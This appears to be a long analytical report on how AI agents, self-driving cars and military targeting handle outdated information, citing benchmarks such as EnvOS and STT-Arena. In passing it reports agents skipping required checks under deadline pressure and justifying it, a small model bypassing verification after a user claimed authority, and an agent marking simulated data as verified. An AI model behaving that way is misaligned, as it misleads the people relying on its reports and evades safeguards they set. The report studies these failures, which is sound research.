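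*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) argues that agents short of time or steps may skip required checks and then justify skipping them. In its travel-planning tests, longer runs and unreliable tools both made agents less likely to keep to the constraints. *BazaarBench* (2026) placed agents in a simulated marketplace. Under deadline pressure, they made 1,921 deals instead of 1,457, and the share of completed purchases linked to a seller's failure rose from 14% to 19%. In nearly all of those cases, the seller had promised the same item to someone else. The increase did not appear in the market that ran on GPT-5.5, so stronger models may resist deadline pressure better.

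### Coarse classes of stakes

Defenders of the fourth view can reply that an agent doesn't need an exact loss for every act. In the running example, losses of 20, 500 and 50,000 give lifetimes of 16 days, 13 hours and eight minutes. If an estimate of the loss is wrong by a factor of three, the lifetime changes by about as much, which is small compared with the gaps between these lifetimes. A designer could therefore sort acts into a few classes in advance and give each class a fixed rule, with a check right before every act in the most serious class. As on the second view, that check makes the estimate of r much less important.

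Models seem able to rank harms well enough for this. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gave models many pairs of harms and asked which harm in each pair was more severe. A single scale reproduced the direction of 98% of the comparisons, and its order was broadly as expected, from short delays to the deaths of 100 people. A designer could use such a ranking to draft the classes, though ranking harms correctly doesn't guarantee that a model will act on the ranking.

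Fixed rules also hold up better under pressure than estimates made on the spot. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users pressed agents to make a change that required valid verification. Both GPT-6 models and several others never made the change without verification, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Yet GPT-6 Luna had given up correct answers under pressure in a separate test. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after a user claimed authority.

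A coarse rule can improve the agent's own choice of what to check. Nakayashiki added one sentence to the instructions, telling models to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options, and decisions consistent with the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. Showing the dates of the latest records had made no clear difference. But in this test, the outdated limit always applied to the tempting option, so the rule pointed to the right memory. It might do much worse where the outdated memory isn't a limit.

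Classifying acts by type alone will sometimes put one in the wrong class. Booking a taxi is usually low-stakes, but it is serious if a wrong address would make the patient miss dialysis. The designer can let the agent move an act into a more serious class when it notices a risk like this, but require a person's approval to move one into a less serious class. An agent under pressure then can't drop checks by persuading itself that an act is less serious.

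## Evidence from self-driving cars on whether live sensing can replace stored maps

An agent that could see everything relevant whenever it acted would never need to rely on an old judgment. Self-driving cars come closer to this ability than most agents, because their sensors take new readings many times a second. But the companies that build them still disagree about how much a car should rely on a stored map.

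Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses high-definition (HD) maps. In a 2020 post, Waymo explained that its cars compare live sensor data with the map, and that a car that finds a change can take another route and share the change with the rest of the fleet. Waymo's 2026 filings with regulators still list map changes among its remedies for safety defects.

Tesla and Wayve rely mainly on live sensing. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said at a 2021 conference that Tesla doesn't map roads in advance with lidar (a laser sensor) and that its cars interpret each scene afresh using eight cameras. Wayve, a London company, calls its driving model "mapless" and says it can drive in new cities without a high-definition map. This approach is cheaper to expand because nobody has to survey a city first or keep the survey current.

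The idea that live sensing can replace stored maps goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model". Brooks thought a robot should look at the world instead of planning from a detailed internal description, because the world is always up to date and leaves nothing out. He added that the robot has to sense the right things, and often enough. Most of the disagreement about maps is over whether a car can do this.

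In practice, both sides combine sensing with stored information. Waymo's cars detect other vehicles and pedestrians live. Tesla said at its 2021 AI Day that its software remembers what the cameras saw moments earlier, such as a lane arrow the car has already passed. A year later, it described feeding a coarse road map, with details such as the number of lanes, into the model that predicts where lanes run. A car without an HD map therefore still acts on judgments that can become out of date.

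### How an HD map goes stale

In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021), two researchers at the self-driving company Argo AI, published the first public dataset of real street changes that made HD maps out of date. For example, a three-lane road became a two-lane road, and a crosswalk's paint disappeared. Mapping vehicles can't revisit every street often enough to catch such changes, so a car that treats an old map as certain may be confidently wrong about where the lanes are.

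Lambert and Hays also estimated how often maps change. They divided six US cities into squares 30 metres across and looked at those that Argo's cars had visited at least five times in five months. Lanes or crosswalks changed in 6.8 of every 1,000 squares in Pittsburgh and 0.7 of every 1,000 in Palo Alto. At the Pittsburgh rate, a given square changes about once in 60 years, but a 10-kilometre route crosses about 333 squares. If squares changed independently, the chance of at least one change on the route within five months would be about 90% in Pittsburgh and 21% in Palo Alto. The true figures are probably lower, since a single repainting job can change many neighbouring squares.

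These figures cover lasting changes on ordinary city streets. Temporary changes are far more common in cities, and Lambert and Hays propose having the car detect them itself by looking for cones and barriers. Roadworks may close a lane for one night, a flood may cover it for an afternoon, and police may block it for a few minutes. A map updated on a fixed schedule will miss most of these changes, even if the updates are frequent.

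A stale map can also cause errors in a car's estimate of its own position. GPS alone may be off by several metres, so the car matches the lines and kerbs it detects against those on the map. If a road crew has moved a line by a metre, the match can shift the estimate. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to identify changed features and exclude them before it calculates the car's position.

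### When the map and the sensors disagree

If the map shows a stop sign that the car doesn't see, someone may have removed the sign, or a parked truck may be hiding it. Stopping anyway delays the car a few seconds. If the map shows an open lane and the sensors detect a row of cones across it, the car should treat the lane as closed. In both cases the car follows whichever source is more restrictive, which is usually a good rule at low speed. On a freeway this rule can be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for a closure that ended yesterday may be hit from behind.

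The car also needs to decide whether to keep the sign on its map. *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) proposed a method called the persistence filter. It starts with an assumption about how long this kind of feature usually lasts, then updates its estimate of the chance that the feature is still there each time a robot looks for it. It allows for the robot missing a feature that is there or detecting one that isn't.

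Let S(t) be the chance, before any new observation, that a sign lasts until at least time t. Let m be the chance that a car misses a sign that is there, and f the chance that it detects one that is gone. If cars look for the sign at times t₁ and t₂ and miss it both times, there are three possibilities:

- The sign is still there, and both cars missed it. This has weight m²S(t₂).
- The sign disappeared between the two visits, so only the first car was mistaken. This has weight m(1 − f)(S(t₁) − S(t₂)).
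- The sign disappeared before the first visit, and both cars were right. This has weight (1 − f)²(1 − S(t₁)).

The chance that the sign is still there is the first weight divided by the sum of all three.

Suppose a sign of this kind lasts 1,000 days on average, and cars miss 10% of the signs that are there and wrongly report 2% of missing signs as present. A car saw the sign on day 0, and the mapping team is certain it was there. By day 10, the chance that it is still there has fallen to 0.99. If a car passes that day and doesn't report the sign, the chance falls to 0.91. If another car doesn't report it on day 20, the chance falls to 0.48, and a third failure to report it on day 30 would lower the chance to 0.09. If the car on day 20 had seen the sign instead, the chance would have risen back above 0.99.

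The filter therefore combines expiry by age with expiry on evidence. With no new observations, it reduces to the constant-rate formula e^(−rt). When there are observations, a miss lowers the estimate more if the feature was less stable to begin with. On a stretch where signs disappear once in 50 days, a single miss on day 10 would lower the chance that a sign is still there to 0.32, compared with 0.91 for the stable sign. Whether 0.48 is low enough to stop obeying a stop sign depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

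The method assumes that misses are independent. If a car checks for a sign twice within a second and the same truck hides it both times, the filter lowers the chance that the sign is still there from 0.99 to 0.51, although the second check adds almost no information. Passes on different days, from different lanes, are much better evidence. Like the constant-rate formula, the basic filter doesn't account for changes that reverse, so it doesn't suit a lane that closes every night and reopens in the morning.

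### Finding changes across a fleet

A company with thousands of cars can collect many such observations, but each may be poor evidence. Lambert and Hays trained models to compare camera images with the map and decide whether the road had changed. Real changes were too rare to train on, so they made artificial ones by altering accurate maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk. Their best model averaged 83.8% accuracy in validation but only 73.4% on the test set, where the changes were real. It recognized 72% of the changed views in the test set and 74% of the unchanged ones.

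At those rates, false alarms would far outnumber real changes in ordinary driving. Lambert and Hays estimated that the chance of encountering a changed square at any moment was about 0.000055. If the model wrongly flags 26% of unchanged views, it raises roughly 6,500 false alarms for every real change it finds. About ten independent passes in a row would have to flag the same place before a change became more likely than not. Lambert and Hays considered the models well short of the accuracy a car would need.

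That was in 2021, and much of the later work makes more use of the old map. In *Mind the Map!* (2023), Sun and colleagues took a model that draws an HD map from live sensor data and also gave it an imperfect existing map. With a noisy map as input, the new model scored 38% higher than the one it was based on. *D2HDMap* (2026) supplies a similar model with stored drivelines, the paths that vehicles follow through a junction, which road markings may not show.

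The difficulty with artificial changes has persisted. When Bateman and colleagues (2024) tested models of this kind on several years of real driving data, models trained on artificially altered maps still did substantially worse when real road changes had made the map out of date. Test sets also cover only some kinds of change. *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for updating the three-dimensional layer of HD maps, notes that the dataset by Lambert and Hays leaves out that layer.

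Du and colleagues describe how the whole process could work:

1. A car downloads the part of the shared map around its approximate position.
2. Its model compares the map with the camera images and sorts features into those that match, those that are outdated and those that are new. An outdated feature usually shows up as one that the model has little confidence in.
3. The car uses the matching features to find its exact position, and can take the changes into account at once.
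4. It sends its observations to a central server, which combines them with those of other cars and updates the shared map.

The server weights each observation by its certainty, which works well for correcting small errors but badly when the road has changed. Suppose the map's position for a line is accurate to about 10 centimetres and a new observation to about 30. The average gives the old position 90% of the weight. If a road crew has moved the line by a metre, the map would move it by only 10 centimetres after the first observation. The system has to detect that the line has moved before it averages, for the same reason that an agent has to distinguish updating a belief from revising it.

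*LDMapNet-U* (2025) describes a system that Baidu Maps has used since April 2024 to update lane-level maps of more than 360 cities. The system shortened the update cycle from three months to a week, so the average wait for an update after a lane is repainted fell from about six weeks to half a week. Weekly updates are still far too slow for a lane that closes for one night.

On a first trip through an area, Du and colleagues' design supports basic functions such as staying in lane and emergency braking. They reserve dense city driving and turns across oncoming traffic for areas where earlier trips have produced a shared map, because the map extends the car's view and fills in what other vehicles hide.

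Some of the apparent success of live mapping may also come from memory. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2024) found that more than 80% of the test and validation samples in one popular dataset were within five metres of a place in the training data. When the training and evaluation data came from separate areas, the scores of some methods fell by more than 45 points. Those models had partly memorized the streets, so a car using one carries a map in its parameters, where nobody can check when a street was observed or correct one street at a time.

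### Waymo's recalls

US companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo's reports describe several failures in which maps or closures played a part. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes how an empty car hit a wooden utility pole on 21 May 2024 while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The defect arose when the map had no hard road edge between a pole and the drivable surface, and the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score". A spokesperson told The Robot Report that it was "a mapping and software issue".

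Nothing in the recall report suggests that the pole had appeared since Waymo mapped the alley. The map was incomplete rather than out of date, and the perception software had a separate error that live sensing didn't correct. Waymo changed both the map and the software. All 672 affected cars had the new map by 6 June, 16 days after the crash.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled cars that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers across a road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles with software from before 7 November 2024. The 2024 report listed both the software and the map as defective, but this one identifies the recalled equipment only by its software. This suggests that the fault was in perception or planning rather than in an outdated map.

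A clearer planning failure occurred on 20 April 2026, when an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. The car had current information and made a bad decision with it, so a fresher map or a better camera might not have helped.

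Waymo's temporary remedy relied on stored information. The company changed the maps and added weather-related restrictions to keep cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. The restrictions reached all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the incident, which shows that a company can distribute a simple prohibition far faster than the corrected map went out in 2024. The remedy made a car that might misjudge water less likely to reach it.

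Roadworks have caused the most trouble. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, which would be a perception failure, or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning failure.

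The Phoenix events come closest to a failure caused by outdated information. The construction was planned in advance, yet the cars were heading for ramps that had closed. The information used to choose their route apparently still listed the ramps as open, although the report doesn't describe what their maps showed. The cars could then have used the signs to correct the error, but they didn't. Waymo addressed both problems by improving how its software recognizes construction zones and changing its operations to identify planned closures beforehand.

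After Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, its cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but that three cars entered coned-off lanes three days later. According to the recall notice Wilkins quotes, the system was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again points to perception and planning.

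California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that the "recurring incursions" into construction zones posed an imminent hazard (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also restricted its freeway driving elsewhere. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways, and that the eleven incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

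Another event that week contributed to the ban. Police cars on Highway 280 were driving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo had the police in view but tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder. This kind of closure moves along the road and lasts a few minutes, so only live sensing could have revealed it, not a map.

These recalls are weak evidence against HD maps. In most of them, the correct information was in front of the car, in the form of signs, cones, water or police, and the car misread it or responded badly. A car without an HD map could make the same mistakes. The recalls also can't show how many errors the maps prevented, since nobody files a report when a map helps a car avoid one.

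### Failures without an HD map

Tesla's record shows what can go wrong when a car depends mainly on its cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-supervised Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency examined whether the software could detect when its cameras were seeing poorly and respond appropriately. Even an up-to-date map wouldn't have shown the pedestrian, but other sensors or a lower speed might have helped.

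A second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025 into about 2.9 million Teslas, is more relevant to maps. It followed reports that the software had driven through red lights and into lanes for oncoming traffic. HD maps typically record where traffic lights are, which lanes they control and which way each lane runs, so a stored map might have prevented some of these errors. However, the opening of an investigation doesn't establish what caused them.

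Several of the red-light reports came from a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA said Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. Cars that kept no record of places could have repeated the same mistake indefinitely. If Tesla's fix was specific to the intersection, it was stored knowledge about a place, and it could become outdated if the lights were moved.

This evidence doesn't show which approach is safer overall, because the two companies' incidents aren't directly comparable. Waymo's cars drive without a person at the wheel, while a Tesla driver may correct an error before it causes a crash.

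### What a car cannot sense in time

For things in plain view, live sensing removes nearly all staleness. A car that senses a lane ten times a second acts on a judgment a fraction of a second old, and a lane rarely changes in that time. The remaining risk is mostly that the judgment was wrong from the start. In the Waymo cases, such errors and bad planning did more damage than old information.

Sensing helps much less with things that are out of view. Suppose a car is going 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and a bend hides a closed lane until the car is 80 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react, it travels 15 metres before braking and has 65 left. To stop in that distance, it must brake at about 6.9 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. At 20 metres per second, it needs only about 2.9, which is firm but ordinary braking.

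A car without a map can compensate by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, as careful human drivers do on unfamiliar roads. But this makes every trip slower to guard against rare road closures, and a car that slows sharply on a freeway creates a hazard.

Slowing down also doesn't help when the car has to decide before it can see what the decision depends on. If a freeway is closed two kilometres beyond the last exit, the car needs that information before it passes the exit. No camera on the car can see that far through traffic and around bends. The car needs an outside report, such as one from the road authority or from another car that has been there. That report can also go out of date, so the car should check it against the signs and cones once the car gets there.

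Sensors can miss some facts even at close range. A camera can show that water covers a road but often can't show how deep it is. A car could work out the depth by comparing the water level with a map of the road's height made on a dry day. The road's height changes so slowly that last year's observation can be more useful here than a live one.

Stored maps suit facts that change slowly or that the car can't see in time, and live sensing suits fast-changing facts in view. Neither is enough when a road closes suddenly and out of sight, because the map predates the closure and the camera detects it too late. A car can learn of such a closure in time only from a prompt notice. Without one, it has to drive as though the road around the corner might be closed.

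## Whether AI agents notice unannounced changes

A self-driving car's sensors take new readings even when the driving software doesn't request them. An agent built on a language model gets information from a booking portal only when it opens a page, so it can miss later changes. A capable enough model might reopen the page without being prompted. Otherwise, the surrounding software has to give the model the current state before the agent acts.

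*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) favours using software to check whether an action went through. It describes a wrapper that does this after a tool call ends in an error or a timeout, before the agent retries. The wrapper made agents more reliable without any change to the model, and the paper concludes that agents "cannot depend only on model reasoning ability".

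But software can only show facts that its designers knew would matter. A clinic can add its current address to its booking form, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent might rely on during an open-ended errand. The agent will notice changes to unlisted facts only if the model checks them again.

### The EnvOS experiments

In the EnvOS clinic task, a session moves after the agent has seen its location on the portal's sessions page, which the agent can still check. Kadu and colleagues ran 16 versions of this task with Claude Opus 5, each under three conditions. The confirmation step showed nothing extra, a reminder to verify the session and a link to its record, or the same reminder and link plus the current location. In the insurance task, where a policy limit changes, the approval step showed either nothing extra or the current policy record. The record included the new limit,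 but the agent still had to work out the amount.

| Model and task | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, clinic | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5, insurance | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, insurance | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, insurance | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic scenario, the agent booked the old location in all 16 runs with nothing added and in all 14 runs that failed with the reminder. It followed the link in only one of 16 runs. In the one run that failed with the new location displayed, it never completed a booking.

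In the insurance task, Opus 5 reopened the policy page after the change in all ten runs when nothing was added to the task. Sonnet 5 did so in only one run, which was also its only success. When the approval step displayed the current policy, Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in all ten runs, but one run failed because its final report was in the wrong format. Gemini approved an outdated amount nine times without the display and never with it, although half of its runs with the display ran out of steps before approving anything. The display therefore prevented outdated approvals more reliably than it helped the agents finish the task.

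Earlier exploratory runs, under looser rules, showed a similar pattern. When a pop-up announced that the session had moved, Opus 5 succeeded in seven of eight tasks. Across a combined 24 runs in which nothing announced or displayed the move, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never reopened the sessions page after the change.

### How the tests were certified

An agent can fail a test like this for reasons unrelated to staleness. In one early version of the clinic test, the change never happened in 3 of 12 runs, because the trigger depended on the agent revisiting a page. In another early run, the scoring program counted a message about a usage limit as a failure by the model.

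Before any model attempts a task, EnvOS now makes five kinds of check:

- The change happens once, after the agent has received the old value, and alters only the intended record.
- What the agent will see matches the database and reaches the agent as planned.
- A script that follows a sound procedure can complete the task.
- Scripts with a known flaw fail it. For example, a script that simply copied the displayed insurance limit failed all ten tasks with nothing extra and three of the ten with the current policy on display.
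- The scoring program accepts valid records and rejects deliberately corrupted ones.

If a check is inconclusive, the task isn't used. After each run, the software determines whether the run was valid before scoring the agent's success, so a faulty test doesn't count against the model. Separately written code then repeats the scoring. The two programs agreed on every run that counted, although for the clinic the second program couldn't confirm that a booking fitted the patient's calendar.

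Kadu and colleagues also tested whether their pipeline would catch corrupted records of past runs. It accepted none of 26 corrupted records in one set as clean. In a harder set, which a Gemini agent designed and generated, it caught 25 of 39 and accepted 12 as clean, while simple log checks caught four. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the verdicts the Gemini agent expected, including some for valid records. The misses are a reason for caution in using these tests to train models, because training could reward a faulty run. They matter less for the clinic result because the difference between conditions is so large.

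### Small samples and many comparisons

Because every task ran under each condition, the statistical test considers only tasks where two conditions gave different results. Showing the current location instead of just the reminder turned 13 failures into successes and no successes into failures. If the display made no difference, each of those 13 tasks would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all of them going the same way would be

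2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.0002.

The same calculation gives 0.008 for Sonnet 5, where eight tasks improved and none got worse. It gives 0.0625 for Gemini, where five improved and none got worse. That is the lowest value possible when only five tasks change, so the Gemini result could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Kadu and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction to their twelve comparisons. It multiplies the smallest probability by 12, the next by 11, the third by 10 and so on. The clinic result remains significant, with a corrected probability of 0.003. The Sonnet 5 result has the third-smallest probability, which rises to 0.078 and is no longer significant.

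That correction is rather strict for the Sonnet 5 result. Five of the twelve comparisons were planned but not completed, including all three with GPT-6, and Kadu and colleagues chose the list of comparisons only after they had the insurance results. Correcting for the seven comparisons that produced results would give 0.039. The display probably did help Sonnet 5, though the evidence is weaker than in the clinic. The reminder added only two successes, too few to show whether it helps.

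The samples are small, so the actual success rates are uncertain. With 0 successes in 16 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, and with 10 in 10 it could be as low as about 70%. These ranges are so far apart that luck can't plausibly explain why Opus 5 did much better on insurance than in the clinic. But each result covers only one kind of task in one simulated office.

The clinic instructions only said where to find the session's location, while the insurance instructions asked for the policy limit "as it stands when you approve". That phrase may have prompted Opus 5 to recheck, but the other two models read the same instructions and reopened the policy only once in 20 runs.

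*Seen Is Set in Stone* suggests that the placement of a reminder matters too. In its simulated worlds, reading certain records locks a fact that the agent needs to change, so the agent should avoid reading them. Adding one sentence to the rules prevented a third to a half of the harmful reads by GPT-6 Luna and two Claude models, and putting the same sentence on every record prevented most of them. In EnvOS, the reminder also appeared at the relevant step and was easy to see, yet Opus 5 nearly always ignored it, possibly because obeying it meant leaving an almost finished booking to do extra work. In the simulated worlds, obeying the reminder meant doing less.

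### What agents do after a change

*STT-Arena* tests whether agents can recover when a change invalidates their plan. In its 227 tasks, a trigger alters the simulated world partway through. For example, a hotel booking times out, a reserved vehicle moves to another depot, or new customs rules close a route. Thirty of the tasks become impossible, and the agent should say so.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, at 35.39%, with 41.8% on the easy tasks and 23.7% on the hard ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about two points of it overall. These scores date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. In a further comparison, all four models scored higher when the triggers were removed, so the changes account for some but not all of the difficulty.

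STT-Arena checks that each change disrupts the original plan, for example by making a tool return an error, so agents often get a sign that something is wrong. In EnvOS, a booking at the old location goes through without an error, which makes it a better test of whether an agent notices a change on its own.

STT-Arena describes three recurring kinds of failure but doesn't count how often each occurred. In one, "stale-state execution", an agent continues with a plan that the change has invalidated. In another, "misdiagnosis of dynamic triggers", it sees that something has gone wrong but misunderstands why. For example, one agent tries to book a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new transit rule makes the passenger ineligible. It retries with the passenger number in different formats, then picks a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applies.

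The third kind is "missing post-adaptation verification", in which the agent adapts but doesn't check the result. A clinic needs 500 vaccine doses, and the warehouse supplying them breaks down. The agent sends 320 doses from a second warehouse and reports success, although a third warehouse has another 200. This agent and the one booking the flight both had evidence of a change but failed to work out what followed from it.

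The example given for stale-state execution doesn't clearly involve staleness. An agent has to ensure that irrigation of a field starts at 07:00 with valves V1, V2 and V3. It finds that only V3 is assigned to the field and assumes that an irrigation schedule exists. It requests one under a guessed name, and the system replies that it can't find that schedule. The agent then tries more than 20 other names, with the same result.

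No trigger fires in the example, and nothing in it suggests that a schedule ever existed, so the agent's belief was wrong from the start rather than stale in the sense used here. The system would give the same reply to a misspelled name, so a second or third guess was reasonable, but a twentieth was not. The agent needed to drop its assumption that the schedule existed and consider creating one. The paper's main text describes this example as an agent retrying a blocked route, which doesn't match the case it prints. If other failures were sorted the same way, the category mixes outdated judgments with mistaken ones.

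*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar reluctance to give up a belief. In 68 (72%) of the runs it analysed, evidence of the agents' mistake appeared before the mistake had visible effects. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one of those 19, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually replanned or retried but kept the false belief, so the problem came back in another form. All these runs contained a mistake, so they don't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

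### Incidents outside the laboratory

Few public incidents have a well-supported cause. The clearest example is from Amazon, whose retail website had several outages in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in a week. According to that report, internal documents blamed Amazon's AI initiatives before someone deleted the passage. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a six-hour outage that blocked checkout and account access.

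Amazon disputes much of this coverage. It says the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton's account doesn't connect the wiki to the six-hour outage, which may have had a different cause.

Nothing in Amazon's account suggests that the facts changed while the tool was working. The wiki was already out of date, so the tool's advice was wrong from the start, and rereading the page would have returned the same text. The tool needed either the date when someone last checked the wiki against the real system, or to check the system directly. An engineer acted on the advice, so this was also a human failure.

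Models have also been wrong about the current date. In November 2025, TechCrunch reported that when Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, the model rejected the claim. Its training data ended in 2024, and Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Gemini dismissed his evidence as fake, then accepted the date once it could search.

Software can prevent this mistake by giving the model the date at the start of each session. An agent that has the date wrong can't work out how old its observations are, so it can't reliably apply a rule based on their age. The software that enforces such a rule should take the time from a clock, not from the model.

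### Explanations for the failure to look again

One explanation is that models have no sense of elapsed time. A page read last week and a page read a moment ago may look the same to a model unless something records when it read them. This could matter a great deal for an agent that resumes a task after several days, but it explains little of what happened in EnvOS. In the Claude insurance runs, the agent had last seen the old limit less than four minutes before approving the claim. A person who knew how much time had passed might still have considered the information current. A rule to recheck anything older than five minutes would never have triggered a recheck, yet Opus 5 rechecked in all ten runs.

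Agents also sometimes fail to check a situation at all, which is a different problem from failing to check it again. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested agents on requests that leave important details unsaid. In one case, a podcast was playing and the phone was connected to another device. Most agents immediately turned on captions in the phone's own settings without checking where the podcast was playing.

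Another explanation is that models rely on what is already in their context. Many of the agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* continued with a mistaken belief even when the evidence against it was in front of them. In the STALE test, described earlier, models often accepted an outdated belief when a question assumed it. But Opus 5's behavior in the clinic doesn't fit this explanation well. It started each step afresh with the current page, a list of its earlier actions and its own short notes, so the old location could reach it only through those notes, that list or the draft booking. When the confirmation page showed a different location, it used the new one in 15 of 16 runs, so it seems to have relied on its old information only until it saw something newer.

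Sometimes the agent does check, but its tools don't show the current state clearly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that believe a command or a page change succeeded when it didn't, partly because pop-ups or badly parsed screens hide the true state. Improving the interface would help more here than checking more often. The interface can't be the main problem in EnvOS, since the agent could read the new location when the page displayed it.

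The explanation that best fits the EnvOS results is that models are trained in environments that change only when the agent acts. In such environments, rechecking uses a step and never prevents a mistake, so training that rewards finished tasks would teach a model not to recheck. STT-Arena compares itself with 17 earlier tests of tool use, and in 13 of them the environment either changes only when the agent acts or doesn't persist at all. If developers train their models on similar tasks, those models would likely fail to recheck.

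There is still little direct evidence on whether AI agents notice unannounced changes. STT-Arena reports that training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks in which the world changes raised its score from 10.6% to 27.2%. More than two-fifths of that gain came from the 30 impossible tasks, where the model learned to recognize that it couldn't succeed. The researchers also edited the training examples so that the agent looked at the world again after a change, diagnosed the problem and verified the result. At an intermediate stage of training, the model scored only 2.0 points higher with the edited examples than with the unedited ones, but it made fewer than half as many tool calls. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same tasks without the changes, so the model may simply have become better at using tools.

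Training in static worlds also doesn't by itself explain why Opus 5 rechecked every insurance policy. Perhaps the model can recheck but does so only when the instructions make clear that the current value matters. If so, a user could get much better results by asking for the address "as it stands when you book", but only from models that respond to such wording.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

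A better test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. During training, one copy would work with records that changed only when the agent changed them, while the other would work with records that people sometimes changed without notice. Both copies would then attempt a new kind of task in which a value changes after the agent reads it and the agent can still check the source.

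The researchers would also independently vary how long ago they tell the agent it last read the value (two minutes or two days) and whether they ask it for the value at the moment of action. If a missing sense of time is the main cause, both copies should recheck far more often when told that two days have passed. If training is the main cause, the copy from the changing world should recheck more often whatever it is told. If the wording matters most, both copies should recheck when asked for the current value and rarely otherwise.

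To test whether an agent trusts old text over newer information, testers should, in some runs, show the new value on an ordinary page that the agent has to visit anyway. If the agent still uses the old value, it has seen the new one and failed to use it, so more frequent rechecks wouldn't help.

Some values should also stay the same, to show whether a copy has learned when to recheck or just rechecks everything. The samples would have to be larger than in EnvOS. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recheck rate from 10% to 30% requires about 60 tasks per condition, nearly four times as many as in the clinic experiment.

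## Evidence from military targeting on whether a warning is enough

Once a judgment has expired, the software around an agent can either warn whoever is about to act on it or block the action until someone has rechecked the situation. In EnvOS, a reminder to check the clinic's location had little effect on what Claude Opus 5 did. Military targeting provides some evidence on how people treat such warnings when mistakes can be fatal.

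The case for a warning is that most old records are still right, and that a commander may have reasons to act that no software can take into account. If an enemy is about to launch a missile, waiting for a new photograph could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The case for a block is that people dismiss warnings when they are in a hurry, as they often are in war.

### Target databases and no-strike lists

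The US military keeps records of foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database, which analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) help to maintain. Before anyone attacks a site, officers have to "develop" it as a target, which includes confirming that it is still a lawful one. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) explains that US doctrine requires current data at this stage and that officers must review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting the label in the database.

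Keeping the database current takes a lot of work. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, relay a documentary interview with a former DIA target analyst, who said that internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst said staff routinely warned their superiors that records had gone years without review, and the leadership considered this acceptable. The analyst also said the agency listed hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran but had fully developed very few of them. Even a small share would be a heavy load, since revalidating 20,000 targets every five years would mean reviewing 16 every working day.

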